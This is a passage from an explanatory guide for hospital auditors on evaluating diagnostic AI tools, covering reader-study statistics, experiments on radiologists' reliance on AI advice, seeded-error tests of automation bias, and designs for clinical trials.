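| 12 readers, 200 cases | 2,400 | 2.0 points |

If the smallest study found a benefit of 5 points, an approximate 95% confidence interval would run from −1.2 to 11.2, so the tool might not help. An analyst who wrongly treated the 600 readings as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval from 1.4 to 8.6, and would conclude that the tool helps. If this hospital can collect 2,400 readings, it would learn more by adding nine readers than by adding 600 cases.

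A department that tests all of its radiologists and wants conclusions only about them can leave out the variation between readers. Its conclusions then don't cover radiologists it hires later, and it still has to treat the cases as a sample.

Many published studies are small or report too little. At the final stage of their review, Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 studies for having fewer than 30 participants. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule detection, notes that no study it included reported results for individual readers and cases. Its confidence intervals are probably too narrow as a result. An auditor who receives a developer's reader study should ask for the results for each reader and case.

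### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, report an unusually large reader study. They recruited 227 radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. The cases came from 324 past patients in Stanford's health system. The tool, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image to give a probability for each of several findings.

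The radiologists always saw the X-ray. In a two-by-two design, they also saw the tool's probabilities, the clinical history, both or neither. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers combined three ways of assigning cases because each has a different weakness.

| Radiologists | Patients each | Assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition, with no patient repeated |
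| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the tool, then with it |

Two weeks is shorter than the washout the FDA recommends, so the researchers checked whether two weeks was long enough. Radiologists moved their estimates towards the tool's probability when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in the previous session.

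The radiologists gave the probability that each finding was present. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they recommended treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a hazy or white area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, who saw the X-ray and the history, provided the reference standard. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%.

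The tool had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of radiologist and tool reached 0.88, so the radiologists' assessments added information. To test whether seeing the tool's output made radiologists more accurate, Agarwal and colleagues measured the gap between each stated probability and the panel's verdict, counted as 0 or 1. The average gap was 0.226 with the X-ray alone. Providing clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%. Showing the tool's output increased it by 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. The 95% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.011, so the experiment was large enough to make an average improvement of more than about 2% unlikely.

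The radiologists did use the tool. When they could see its probabilities, their own moved 18% closer to them, and they took about 4% longer per patient. The tool's effect was about the same with and without clinical history, so withholding the history in this experiment would have made the radiologists look less accurate without changing the tool's estimated benefit.

The average hides effects in opposite directions. Seeing the tool's prediction brought radiologists closer to the panel when the tool was confident that a finding was absent (a probability below 20%), but made them less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own and made those who were already confident that nothing was there less accurate. A reader study should therefore report results by the tool's confidence and by the physician's.

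### How the radiologists combined two opinions

Extra information should never make an ideal decision-maker worse on average, because she could disregard it. To explain why it made some readings worse, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist updates her opinion. The model uses odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(*L*) + *d* × log(own odds)

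The physician's own odds are those she would give without the tool. *L*, the likelihood ratio of the tool's output, is how many times more likely that output is in patients with the finding than in patients without it. The weights *b* and *d* describe how strongly she relies on the tool and on herself, respectively. An ideal reader gives both a weight of 1 and calculates *L* given what she already knows from the image.

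The radiologists departed from this ideal by giving the tool's evidence much less weight than their own (the researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88). They also behaved as if the tool's evidence were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

Take a patient whose odds of having a finding are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the image, a probability of 20%. The radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as likely in patients with the finding as in those without. The tool's output also has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, she could multiply them:

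1/4 × 3 × 3 = 9/4, a probability of 69%

But if the tool has responded to exactly the same shadow, it has told her nothing new, and she should count the evidence once:

1/4 × 3 = 3/4, a probability of 43%

With the weights from the experiment, she would arrive at about 51%. This is too high if the evidence overlaps completely and too low if it is independent. A physician can therefore underweight a tool and still move too far towards its estimate.

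Underweighting the tool's output cannot alone explain the harm. If a radiologist weighs her own evidence correctly, judges its overlap with the tool's evidence correctly and adjusts her estimate too little, an ideal reader would also change any decision she changes. Neglecting the overlap can lead her to adjust too far or in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity and the tool gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for an opacity. But if a radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow and put the probability at 60%, it may be a reason to lower her estimate, because the tool's lower probability already takes the same shadow into account. When the tool's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment tended to raise their estimates, whereas the ideal reader in the model would have lowered hers.

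The researchers sorted the unaided assessments by what would happen if the radiologist treated the tool's evidence as independent.

| Effect of assuming independence | Share of assessments | Observed change in the gap with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without overstating the tool's evidence | 25.1% | −0.095 (better) |
| Right direction, but overstating the evidence | 52.4% | +0.032 (worse) |
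| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 (worse) |

This pattern supports the explanation, but less firmly than the main result. The researchers had not preregistered the model and could estimate it only from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without the tool.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper, divides a tool's effect into the benefit of what it adds to the physician's knowledge and the harm from her mistakes in using it. In the paper's model, a physician who ignores the overlap between the tool's information and her own still benefits from the tool if the overlap is small. With moderate overlap, a weak tool makes her decisions worse and a sufficiently strong one improves them. With high overlap, the best decisions always come from either the physician or the tool alone. A hospital choosing between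 two products therefore has another reason to compare their overlap with its physicians as well as their accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should handle each case, given the tool's output and the cost of a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, the best policy assigned most cases to the tool alone or to a radiologist who could not see its output. When missed findings were weighted heavily enough, radiologists took part in 51% of cases. The calculation compares only these options for a single finding. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew how the hospital had chosen their cases, but they might read differently if they learned that they see only the cases that are difficult for the tool.

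### Limits of the experiment

Agarwal and colleagues first published their results in 2023 and tested an academic algorithm from 2019. A stronger tool would give confident answers more often and might avoid some of the harm, but radiologists who give it too little weight would also miss more of its benefit. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

The reference standard is a panel's opinion, so "accuracy" means agreement with five specialists. Specialists on such panels often disagree with each other. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists read independently. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all five agreed that it was present in 32 X-rays and absent in 200, but they disagreed on more than half. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their analysis with other reference standards, and the tool's rank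 changed considerably.

| Reference standard | Share of radiologists the tool outperformed | Change in the gap with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's average above 50% (main analysis) | 78% | +0.003 |
| Panel's average above 30% | 78% | −0.001 |
| Only cases with a clear panel verdict | 61% | +0.007 |
| Other participants, who saw the X-ray and history | 43% | +0.008 |
| Other participants, who saw only the X-ray | 48% | +0.019 |

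The last two standards favour the radiologists, because each one scores higher when she agrees with her peers. They still show that "better than 78% of radiologists" depends heavily on who defines the right answer. The finding that assistance brings no large benefit depends less on the choice of standard. Even the standard most favourable to assistance, which used the panel's average probability without converting it to yes or no, showed an improvement of only about 3%.

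The radiologists also had little experience with this tool. They saw 50 example cases with its output and had to pass a comprehension test, but they did not work with it for months or learn afterwards which of their decisions were right. Long use with feedback might teach them when to trust it, or might make them less careful. They also knew their answers would not affect patients. But a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference, and they performed about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the scans at Stanford.

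### Later analyses of the same data

The researchers released their data, and others have used it to study who benefits from assistance. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed yes-or-no accuracy for all 227 radiologists across 15 findings. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the tool and 90.61% with it. This small gain is compatible with the original result because Martin included more findings and counted only whether a probability was on the correct side of 50%.

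Martin found that radiologists tended to gain more if they were less accurate without the tool or better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Among equally well calibrated radiologists, unaided accuracy one standard deviation lower was associated with an extra gain of 0.69 percentage points. Among equally accurate radiologists, calibration one standard deviation better was associated with an extra 0.49 points. These are associations, so training radiologists to judge their own accuracy might not produce the same gain. Recording physicians' confidence in a reader study is still useful, because accuracy and calibration together predict who will benefit better than accuracy alone.

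*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) compares X-ray readings made with and without the tool's output. Clinicians took longer on average with the output, but the recorded time includes looking at it and entering answers. An auditor who finds that a tool slows physicians down therefore can't assume they spent the extra time thinking about the case.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, used the radiologists' responses to test a method for deciding when to consult a person and what to show her. The method can adjust to a change in the cost of a specialist's time without retraining. On this task and two others, it matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested. They calculated these results from existing answers, and no radiologist has worked under the resulting policy.

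### What else changes the result

The 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed support few general rules about who benefits from AI. Nine found that it improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six that it helped non-experts more, and two that it helped experts more. Experts tended to accept less of the AI's advice, which protected some of them from its errors but also reduced what they could gain.

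Explanations of the AI's output also had mixed effects. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found an improvement, six found no difference and two found a decline. In some studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. An audit therefore still needs to test physicians with the explanation on the screen, even if the developer claims the tool is "explainable".

Several other conditions matter, though the evidence for most of them comes from only one or two studies. Clinicians who distrusted AI beforehand usually followed it less. In one study, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when its output was worded as an instruction than as neutral information. In another, time pressure made clinicians less accurate on their own, but relying on the AI offset the loss. A reader study without a time limit could therefore underestimate both how much physicians on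 a busy shift rely on the tool and how much it helps them. The auditor should show the output in the same form physicians will see at work, and ideally repeat some readings under realistic time pressure.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only one followed how clinicians' use of the AI changed over time. Twelve used simulated AI advice, and three used LLMs. The evidence is especially limited for tools that physicians can question, because what a physician sees depends partly on what she asks.

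### What an auditor can conclude

A well-run reader study of the clot detector might support a statement as specific as this: "Radiologists like ours, reading scans like ours with version 3 of the software at its current threshold, found 4 percentage points more of the clots than they did without it (95% confidence interval 1 to 7), and their specificity fell by less than 1 point." If the developer ran the study elsewhere, the auditor has to check how closely the study's readers, scans, threshold and display match the hospital's. After a software update or a change of threshold, the statement applies only to the old configuration.

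The auditor should decide in advance the smallest improvement that would justify using the tool. If the hospital needs at least 2 points, an interval from −1 to 1 shows that the tool falls short under the study's conditions, while an interval from −6 to 8 shows only that the study was too small to tell whether it does. Reports often describe both results as "no significant difference".

Some products may not have a reader study. The FDA requires evidence of better reader performance for certain software that marks abnormalities on images, but its reader-study guidance does not cover triage software. A hospital that wants radiologists to use a triage tool's flags to find more clots may have to run the study itself.

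A study can show a good average result while including very few of the tool's mistakes. In a study of 200 scans, half of them with a clot, the detector in the worked example would miss about 12 clots and raise 14 false alarms. These are too few to estimate precisely how often radiologists catch each kind of error. Adding scans chosen because the tool got them wrong would distort the estimate of its average benefit, so researchers measure physicians' responses to wrong outputs in separate experiments.

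## Testing what physicians do when the tool is wrong

A seeded-error test measures how often physicians catch a tool's mistakes. Researchers mix a known number of wrong outputs with right ones, do not tell the physicians which are which, and score the two groups of cases separately. To test the clot detector, an auditor could mix scans that the software got wrong in standalone testing with scans that it got right, and have radiologists report them all with its output on the screen.

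### Measuring reliance

The two basic results are the physicians' accuracy when the tool is right and their accuracy when it is wrong. If the physicians also record a diagnosis before they see the output, the auditor can calculate two more:

- the share of correct first judgements abandoned, out of the cases that the physician first got right and the tool got wrong
- the share of correct advice rejected, out of the cases that the physician first got wrong and the tool got right.

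In the paired-error formula, these are *s* and 1 − *r*. Many researchers report the opposite shares, which they call relative self-reliance (correct judgements kept) and relative AI reliance (correct advice adopted). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) restricts both measures to cases where the person and the system initially disagree, because their agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the system.

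A physician who accepts every output never rejects correct advice, but she abandons every correct judgement that the tool contradicts. If she ignores the tool, she keeps all her correct judgements but rejects any correct advice that contradicts her. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that rules out both habits because it requires her to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

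Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians with a language model that cites its sources. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answer to each and could change her own. The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes. The results imply these counts:

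| | Model right (644 decisions) | Model wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before seeing the model's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) |
| Physician right after seeing it | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) |

The physicians abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted (35%) and rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it could have helped them (36%). Wrong advice lowered their accuracy from 52% to 34%, a loss of about 18 percentage points. The 56-point gap in the bottom row overstates this loss because the physicians were already less accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because the model was right seven times out of eight.

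Some studies report automation bias as a single rate, but its meaning depends on which decisions are included in the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time, and the paper cites rates of 6% to 11% from other specialties. In the dermatology study, the 17 abandoned answers are 35% of the decisions in which a physician could make this mistake, but 2% of all 736 decisions.

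For a tool that gives a number, such as a risk score, an auditor can measure how far the physician moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (tool's estimate − first estimate)

If a physician first puts the risk of sepsis at 20%, sees an AI score of 60% and settles on 40%, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of cancer risk in which general practitioners gave AI advice an average weight of about 0.54. In their own experiment, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct estimates more often, but it increased their reliance on the AI and made the resulting errors larger.

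### The mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known seeded-error test. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast findings that helps determine the next steps in care. They believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

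| Radiologists' experience | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a reader study with very few wrong suggestions would have missed most of the difference between them.

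The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged not testing the radiologists without AI. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misclassified anyway. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) describes an older study by Alberdi and colleagues that included this comparison. When software failed to mark a cancer, readers using it reported cancer in 21% of cases, compared with 46% for readers without it.

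Bernstein and colleagues analysed five radiologists who read 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, the first without AI. In the other three, the researchers supplied invented AI results, 12 of them wrong. Four of the wrong results labelled an X-ray with cancer as normal. The radiologists missed these cancers 2.7% of the time without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with it. The other eight labelled an X-ray without cancer as abnormal. The radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT scan for these 51.4% of the time without AI and at least 80.5% of the time with it. The numbers are small, since five radiologists reading four X-rays with cancer make only 20 readings per session.

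A sixth radiologist had partly seen through the cover story, so the researchers excluded those results. A hospital that tests its own staff faces the same problem, because a radiologist who suspects that some outputs are deliberately wrong will probably check them more carefully than usual.

### Invented errors and the tool's own

Researchers who invent errors can show the same case with a correct output and with an incorrect one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 15 breast-imaging cases, one with a correct cancer risk estimate and one with an incorrect one. Each radiology resident saw only one version of a case, so differences in difficulty between cases could not explain the results. But invented errors may be easier or harder to notice than those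 a real product makes.

The tool's own errors are more realistic, but they often cluster in difficult cases, so the auditor has to know how well physicians diagnose those cases without the tool. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had an AI assistant generate suggestions during 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients, but displayed them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if she could see it and 38.8% if she could not. Physicians might therefore have made more than two-thirds of these errors anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Overall, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three more often when they could see the suggestions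 (74.6% against 62.3%).

Missed findings and false alarms can also affect readers differently. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested commercial AI software with 10 mammography readers, who read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% for the 14 cases where the software missed a cancer. They also looked slightly less intently at these images. But for the 14 cases where the software raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

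The software's display may explain this improvement. It gave each marked area a suspicion score, and on one healthy mammogram the scores were between 10% and 35%. Six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious on that image without the software, but only two did with it. The readers may have taken the low scores as reassurance. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, where the supposed AI result was simply "abnormal", false alarms led to more unnecessary scans. The effect of a false alarm may therefore depend on how the software displays it.

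### A trial with trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians recruited in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases. The other half received recommendations without these errors.

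Reviewers scored each physician's answers without knowing which group she was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), she earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against them, for her final choice and for the next steps. The average score was 73.3% with the faulty recommendations and 84.9% with the error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

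The comparison group had error-free AI, so the trial measures the harm from errors, not the net effect of using the tool. If physicians without AI would have scored 65% on these cases, the tool helped even the group that received faulty recommendations, but if they would have scored 80%, it lowered that group's score.

The average also understates the harm in the faulty cases, because it includes three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six cases would be about 23 points in the three faulty ones. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation was probably even larger.

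### From susceptibility to expected accuracy

A seeded-error test measures susceptibility, meaning what happens when a physician sees a wrong output. To estimate her accuracy at work, the auditor also needs to know how often the tool is wrong. If *e* is its error rate, then:

aided accuracy = (1 − *e*) × accuracy when right + *e* × accuracy when wrong

In the mammography experiment, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, so *e* was 30%. For the most experienced radiologists, this gives:

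0.70 × 82.3 + 0.30 × 45.5 = 71.3%

If the tool were wrong in only 5% of cases, their accuracy would be:

0.95 × 82.3 + 0.05 × 45.5 = 80.5%

For the least experienced radiologists, the same calculation gives 61.7% and 76.7%. Whether the tool helps still depends on unaided accuracy. Suppose the most experienced radiologists would classify 75% of mammograms correctly on their own. They would benefit on average as long as the error rate stayed below:

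(82.3 − 75) / (82.3 − 45.5) = 20%

These calculations assume that physicians respond to a wrong output the same way however rare it is, but rarity may change their response. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites well-documented evidence that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for it longer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent in non-medical work, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an obvious error makes people more careful only briefly.

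Radiologists who see wrong suggestions in 30% of cases may therefore be more alert than they would be with a more accurate tool. Suppose that, at an error rate of 5%, the most experienced radiologists classified only 20% of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly, instead of 45.5%. Their overall accuracy would be 79.2% instead of 80.5%, a difference that a hospital might never notice. But they would fail to correct 40 of the 50 wrong suggestions in every 1,000 mammograms, instead of 27. Frequent errors could also make physicians distrust correct advice, so a test with many errors may understate how much the tool helps them when it is right.

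Testing at a realistic error rate takes many more readings. An auditor needs roughly 96 readings of wrong outputs to estimate the share of errors physicians catch, give or take about 10 percentage points, even if every reading is independent. That means 320 readings in total when 30% of outputs are wrong and about 1,900 when 5% are. A hospital that can't collect that many could run most of the test with a high error rate and a smaller part with a low one, to see whether physicians catch a much smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

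### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these show the ordinary influence of bad information. A wrong suggestion makes physicians reason less well, but it might have the same effect if it came from a colleague. If so, automation is not the cause, and "automation bias" is a misleading name for the effect.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both the radiologists and the other physicians much less accurate, and the stated source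 made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from AI, yet they relied on it just as much. An auditor who asks physicians whether they trust a tool may therefore learn little about how they use it.

The source of advice may matter when the advice is correct. In the follow-up study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, which used only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from AI.

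To separate the two explanations, an auditor can give some physicians a wrong output labelled as AI, others the same output labelled as a colleague's opinion, and others no advice. Comparing the AI group with the no-advice group measures the harm from the wrong output, which is what matters to patients. Comparing the AI group with the colleague group shows whether the harm depends on physicians thinking the advice came from a machine. If it doesn't, warning physicians about AI may do less good than teaching them to check any suggestion against the evidence.

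Even if physicians respond to advice from a tool and from a colleague in the same way, the tool can mislead them more often. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves. Software can offer a suggestion on every scan, before the physician has formed an opinion, and a flaw in a model can affect every hospital that uses it.

The study also shows how easily an auditor could misjudge individuals, because two cases with wrong advice are far too few to identify which radiologists need help. About 28% of the radiologists got both cases right, and about 28%, whom Gaube and colleagues call "susceptible", got both wrong. But if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting wrong advice, a quarter would get both right and a quarter both wrong by luck alone.

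### Accuracy cues

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial posted in June. They gave six written cases to 72 physicians with AI training, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points.

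The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case rating. Besides reminding physicians to be careful, the rating gives them a second opinion from three other models. Those models may detect an error that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's answer more easily than errors that LLMs tend to share, such as those in the primary care cases that five AI systems all got wrong. If the models share an error, the traffic light could be green. A hospital should test such a cue on its own tool's errors before relying on it.

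### Explanations and citations

An explanation helps only if it gives physicians a way to recognise a wrong answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The table shows how often the radiologists followed the model. The ranges reflect whether the explanation itself was correct.

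| GPT-4 output | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working without AI, the largest gain of the three formats. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians notice the model's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%, against 75% for a single diagnosis). In cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format had no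 significant advantage.

The ranked list's failure is surprising, because physicians use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so the physician stops looking for others.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When the model was correct, physicians who were initially wrong adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they found a supporting source and 34.0% of the time if they did not. When the model was wrong, physicians who were initially right kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they found no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 if they found one. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, and physicians already persuaded by the answer might have judged its sources more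 generously. Still, an auditor should include wrong answers with convincing citations, because they may be the hardest to catch.

### Training, experience and the design of the screen

Qazi and colleagues' first trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of AI training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because, as *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the trial had no untrained group.

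Clinical experience seems to protect physicians from a tool's errors, though the amount of protection varies between studies. In the breast-imaging simulation by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, wrong risk estimates cut the accuracy of early-stage residents' management decisions from 77.3% to 45.3%, while advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. But in the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions affected radiologists with far more experience than these residents. This may be because the residents read written descriptions of the findings, which they could compare directly with the risk estimate, while the radiologists had to interpret images. The simulation also had only 10 residents in each group.

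*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an even starker contrast. When software suggested the wrong conclusion about autism, clinicians still in training were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. But the results imply that only 10 decisions involved a wrong suggestion, which is too few to estimate the difference, though the contrast is a reason to run a larger test.

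Changing the software's design may be easier than changing the people who use it. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, the supposed AI called some X-rays normal when they showed cancer. Radiologists missed 33.0% of these cancers when the AI drew no boxes, and 20.7% when it drew boxes around suspicious areas on other X-rays. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort, which left radiologists more attention for X-rays without one. However, the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also have contributed.

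The radiologists also recommended slightly fewer unnecessary scans when they believed the hospital would not keep the AI result on file (80.5% against 86.0%). This complicates one of the safeguards Dratsch proposes in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), making users feel accountable for their decisions. A radiologist who expects to answer for disagreeing with the software may find it safer to agree. An auditor needs the AI results to find errors, so rather than delete them, a hospital could make clear that it will judge an override by the evidence available at the time.

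Experimental evidence also supports making overrides easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them required extra work.

An auditor has to test any of these remedies on correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because a warning can make physicians reject both. In the paired-error example, suppose a physician corrects 60% of her own errors with the tool's help and adopts 40% of the tool's. Her error rate is 1.5 + 3.2 + 2.4 = 7.1%. After a stern warning about AI mistakes, she adopts only 20% of the tool's errors but also corrects only 40% of her own. Her error rate rises to 1.5 + 4.8 + 1.2 = 7.5%, even though her over-reliance on the tool has halved.

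## Trials of the whole diagnostic pathway in patients

In reader studies and seeded-error tests, physicians know that no patient's treatment depends on their answers. Radiologists may respond differently to the same output in a clinic, where dismissing a flag may leave a cancer untreated and accepting one may send a healthy woman for a biopsy. The experiments also end with the diagnosis, so researchers need clinical trials to find out what happens to patients afterwards.

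### Why finding more disease is not enough

Extra diagnoses help patients only if they lead to better treatment. The clot detector that DePry and colleagues describe was accurate, but patients did not start treatment sooner. A tool can also overdiagnose, meaning it finds disease that would never have caused symptoms. This raises the number of cases detected, but these patients only undergo treatment they did not need.

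The outcomes that matter most to patients are often rare and have many causes. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measures that researchers can clearly attribute to the tool and measures with more clinical meaning, such as deaths. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients scanned for a lung clot are later found to have one that the radiologist missed, and the clot detector would reduce this to 7. A trial with the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 29,000 patients. The hospital in the worked example scans 1,000 a year, so it will have to rely on trials from elsewhere.

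### Randomising patients, physicians or clinics

Randomising individual patients gives the most evenly matched groups, but the same physicians then usually treat patients in both. This can cause contamination, in which the tool affects the care of patients in the comparison group. A radiologist who has seen software mark faint cancers may start looking for them when she reads without it, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. She could also become less careful without its help, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

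Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising physicians, so that each works only with the tool or only without it. However, patients of the same physician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less new information. The design effect measures how many more patients the trial needs as a result:

design effect = 1 + (patients per physician − 1) × correlation between patients of the same physician

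In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a Kenyan trial of an LLM aid, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician. This implies a correlation of only about 0.006 between patients of the same clinician. Even with so small a correlation, 9,000 patients would provide no more information than 6,000 randomised individually.

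A third option is to randomise whole clinics or periods. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues had four Swiss emergency departments alternate between periods with and without software that suggests diagnoses, in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*. According to heise online's *Study*, the software did not help. In this design, everyone in a department works the same way at any one time, but physicians may remember in one period what they learned in the previous one.

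### Non-inferiority margins and independent outcomes

A hospital may want a new pathway that saves work even if patients do no better, as long as they do not do much worse. A non-inferiority trial tests whether they do much worse. The researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they would accept. With a margin of 20%, the pathway passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of bad outcomes (new pathway divided by old) lies below 1.20. To show that the new pathway is better, the whole interval would have to lie below 1.

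Contamination and departures from the protocol usually make the two groups more alike. This makes a benefit harder to detect in a trial designed to show one, but it can help a worse pathway pass a non-inferiority trial. An auditor should therefore check how many patients received the care the trial assigned them.

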